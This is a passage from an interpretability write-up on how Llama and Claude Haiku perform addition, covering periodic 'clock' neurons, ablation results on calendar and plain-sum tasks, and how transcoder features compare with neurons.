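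The neurons fall into six groups, each with a different period, ranging from 2 to 100. Neurons in the period-5 group respond in a pattern that repeats every five numbers and write to the circle with period 5, and the other groups work the same way. Each group computes the remainder of the sum when divided by its period. For 6+8, the period-2 group adds two even numbers and gets an even sum. The period-5 group adds remainders of 1 and 3 to get 4. The period-10 group adds 6 and 8 to get a last digit of 4. Together with the results from the longer periods, these identify the sum as 14.

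Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. When the researchers set only those two to zero, Llama's probability shifted from the right month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This fits the Clock, in which short periods separate neighbouring numbers.

The main tests involved all 28 neurons at once:

| Task | Llama unaltered | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
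| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% |

The calendar rows cover offsets of up to one cycle. "Only the 28 kept" means that the researchers switched off all the other neurons in this one MLP and left the rest of Llama intact. The 28 neurons therefore provide most of what this layer contributes to addition. The losses on plain sums came mainly when both operands were large, and the researchers suspect that their cutoff excluded some neurons with long periods.

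The 28 neurons are important, but other parts of the model must also contribute, because Llama still answers half the hour questions correctly with all 28 set to zero. Random guessing would get 4% right.

Reversing the signs of the neurons' activations causes more errors than removing the neurons. Unlike Haiku's transcoder features, these neurons normally take both positive and negative values. Reversing a group moves its output to the opposite side of its circle, a shift of 5 for period 10 and 10 for period 20. The circles then support different answers, which may be why so few sums are still correct.

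### A lookup table or a rotation?

The 28 neurons also provide evidence on whether models add by lookup or by rotation. A gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums. On the hours task, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum responds mainly to the starting time and the other mainly to the offset. In one neuron from the period-5 group, the first sum is active when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The product depends on both conditions, much like one of Haiku's lookup-table features.

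There are too few such neurons for a complete table, though. Two numbers can have 25 pairs of remainders when divided by 5, but the period-5 group has only six neurons. There are 100 pairs of last digits but only 28 addition neurons in total. Each of the six neurons contributes an arrow on the period-5 circle, with a length that depends on the inputs, and the arrows add up to one that points at the correct remainder. This is closer to the Clock than to a table with a separate entry for each pair of digits.

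This does not prove that Llama rotates anything in plain sums. In those sums, none of the 28 neurons cleanly separates the two operands, and Llama seems to start combining them before layer 18. An earlier layer could still contain something like table entries.

### What a transcoder finds at the same layer

Layer 18 is a rare case where a transcoder can be checked against neurons that researchers have already tested. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this with three transcoders for the layer in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They had trained one themselves and took the other two from LlamaScope, a public collection. Both have ties to Anthropic, whose attribution graphs depend on transcoders.

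They selected features the way the earlier study had selected neurons, by how much each one writes to the answer directions for sums. This gave 50 features in their own transcoder, and 48 and 87 in the two public ones. The features had the same periods as the neurons. Most were what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, which read and write in nearly the same directions as a single neuron.

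Of the 87 features in the larger public transcoder, 63 closely matched a neuron. That is a little over two per neuron, which makes sense because transcoder features can't be negative, so it takes two to cover a neuron that can be either positive or negative. Over a grid of plain sums, the activity of these 63 features correlated with that of their neurons at 0.78 on average. The other 24 matched no neuron well, and only 10 of them were active on any of the sums.

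The researchers then subtracted features' contributions from the MLP's output and measured Llama's accuracy on plain sums:

| What they removed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 that match neurons | 75.2% |
| The 24 that do not | No noticeable change |

Shabalin and Piotrowski's figures don't quite support their view that the 24 are products of incomplete training. If the 24 did nothing, removing all 87 should give about the same accuracy as removing the 63, but it is almost 45 points lower. Either the 24 can compensate for the others when those are removed, or one of the figures is wrong. The paper adds to the doubt by attributing the fall to 30.6% to the neuron-like features alone in the main text, but to all 87 in the appendix.

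At this layer, the transcoder features that write most strongly to the sum kept the neurons' periods, so a transcoder doesn't inevitably break a circle into unrelated pieces. This result applies only partly to Haiku, because these transcoders cover one layer each, while Haiku's transcoder writes to many. The selection would also have missed any feature that writes mostly elsewhere.

Worryingly, the 24 poor matches passed the same selection as the 63 good ones. Without the neurons for comparison, a reader could not have used the selection score to tell them apart. Retraining is another check. On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. In one common design, about 8% of the features in a transcoder with 262,144 features had a close match in the other transcoder of the pair. In the JumpReLU design, which Haiku's transcoder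 also uses, about a quarter did.

The exact form of a feature found by one transcoder may depend on that transcoder. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* supports the view that cross-layer transcoders can find real structure, but its results hint that different sparse models may divide up a mechanism differently. Before treating a feature as part of the model, one would want to see it recur when the transcoder is retrained, match something in the model's own neurons, or change the output when removed. Haiku's `_6 + _9` feature has passed a test of the last kind. Outsiders can't run the other two tests, which require Haiku's weights.

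### Reuse in Haiku and in Llama

Both models seem to reuse addition outside plain sums, but the evidence differs in several ways:

| | Haiku's journal citation | Llama's calendar questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts behind the interventions | One | 1,538 |
| Kind of text | An existing passage | Questions written for the study |
| Direction of the test | From plain sums to the citation | Both ways |
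| What the two tasks share | One lookup-table feature, plus a few others in the graph | A whole addition step |
| Who can repeat it | Anthropic | Anyone with suitable hardware |

The single change in the citation's year, from 1995 to 1998, could be luck, but the Llama results are success rates over many questions and are well above chance.

Testing in both directions rules out more explanations than testing in one. The swap in the citation couldn't rule out a feature that only signals a final digit. The corresponding explanation for Llama, that the copied activity only signals "February", fails because such a signal couldn't make a plain sum come out as 14.

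The Llama result is much better evidence that a model has one general way of adding, because it concerns the step that turns two inputs into a sum, while the Haiku result concerns one entry of an addition table.

The citation in the Haiku example wasn't written to test addition and leaves out one of the numbers to add, whereas the Llama study's questions state both the starting point and the offset. Feucht and colleagues also tried some less direct wordings, and the 28 neurons still mattered. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on questions about the time of a flight from 39% to 23%. But Llama did poorly on several of these wordings. Its accuracy on when a pregnant woman would give birth was only 19%, and rose to 27% when the rest of the layer's MLP was turned off. The study also covers only one model, leaves out subtraction ("four months before July") and doesn't explain how Llama turns 14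 into February.

Testing Llama on journal citations would make the two cases more comparable. The test would need journals whose founding years Llama can recall and volumes that it dates correctly. If setting the 28 neurons to zero made Llama misdate the volumes but still recall the founding years, Llama would be using its shared addition step in the kind of text where Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku using its own.
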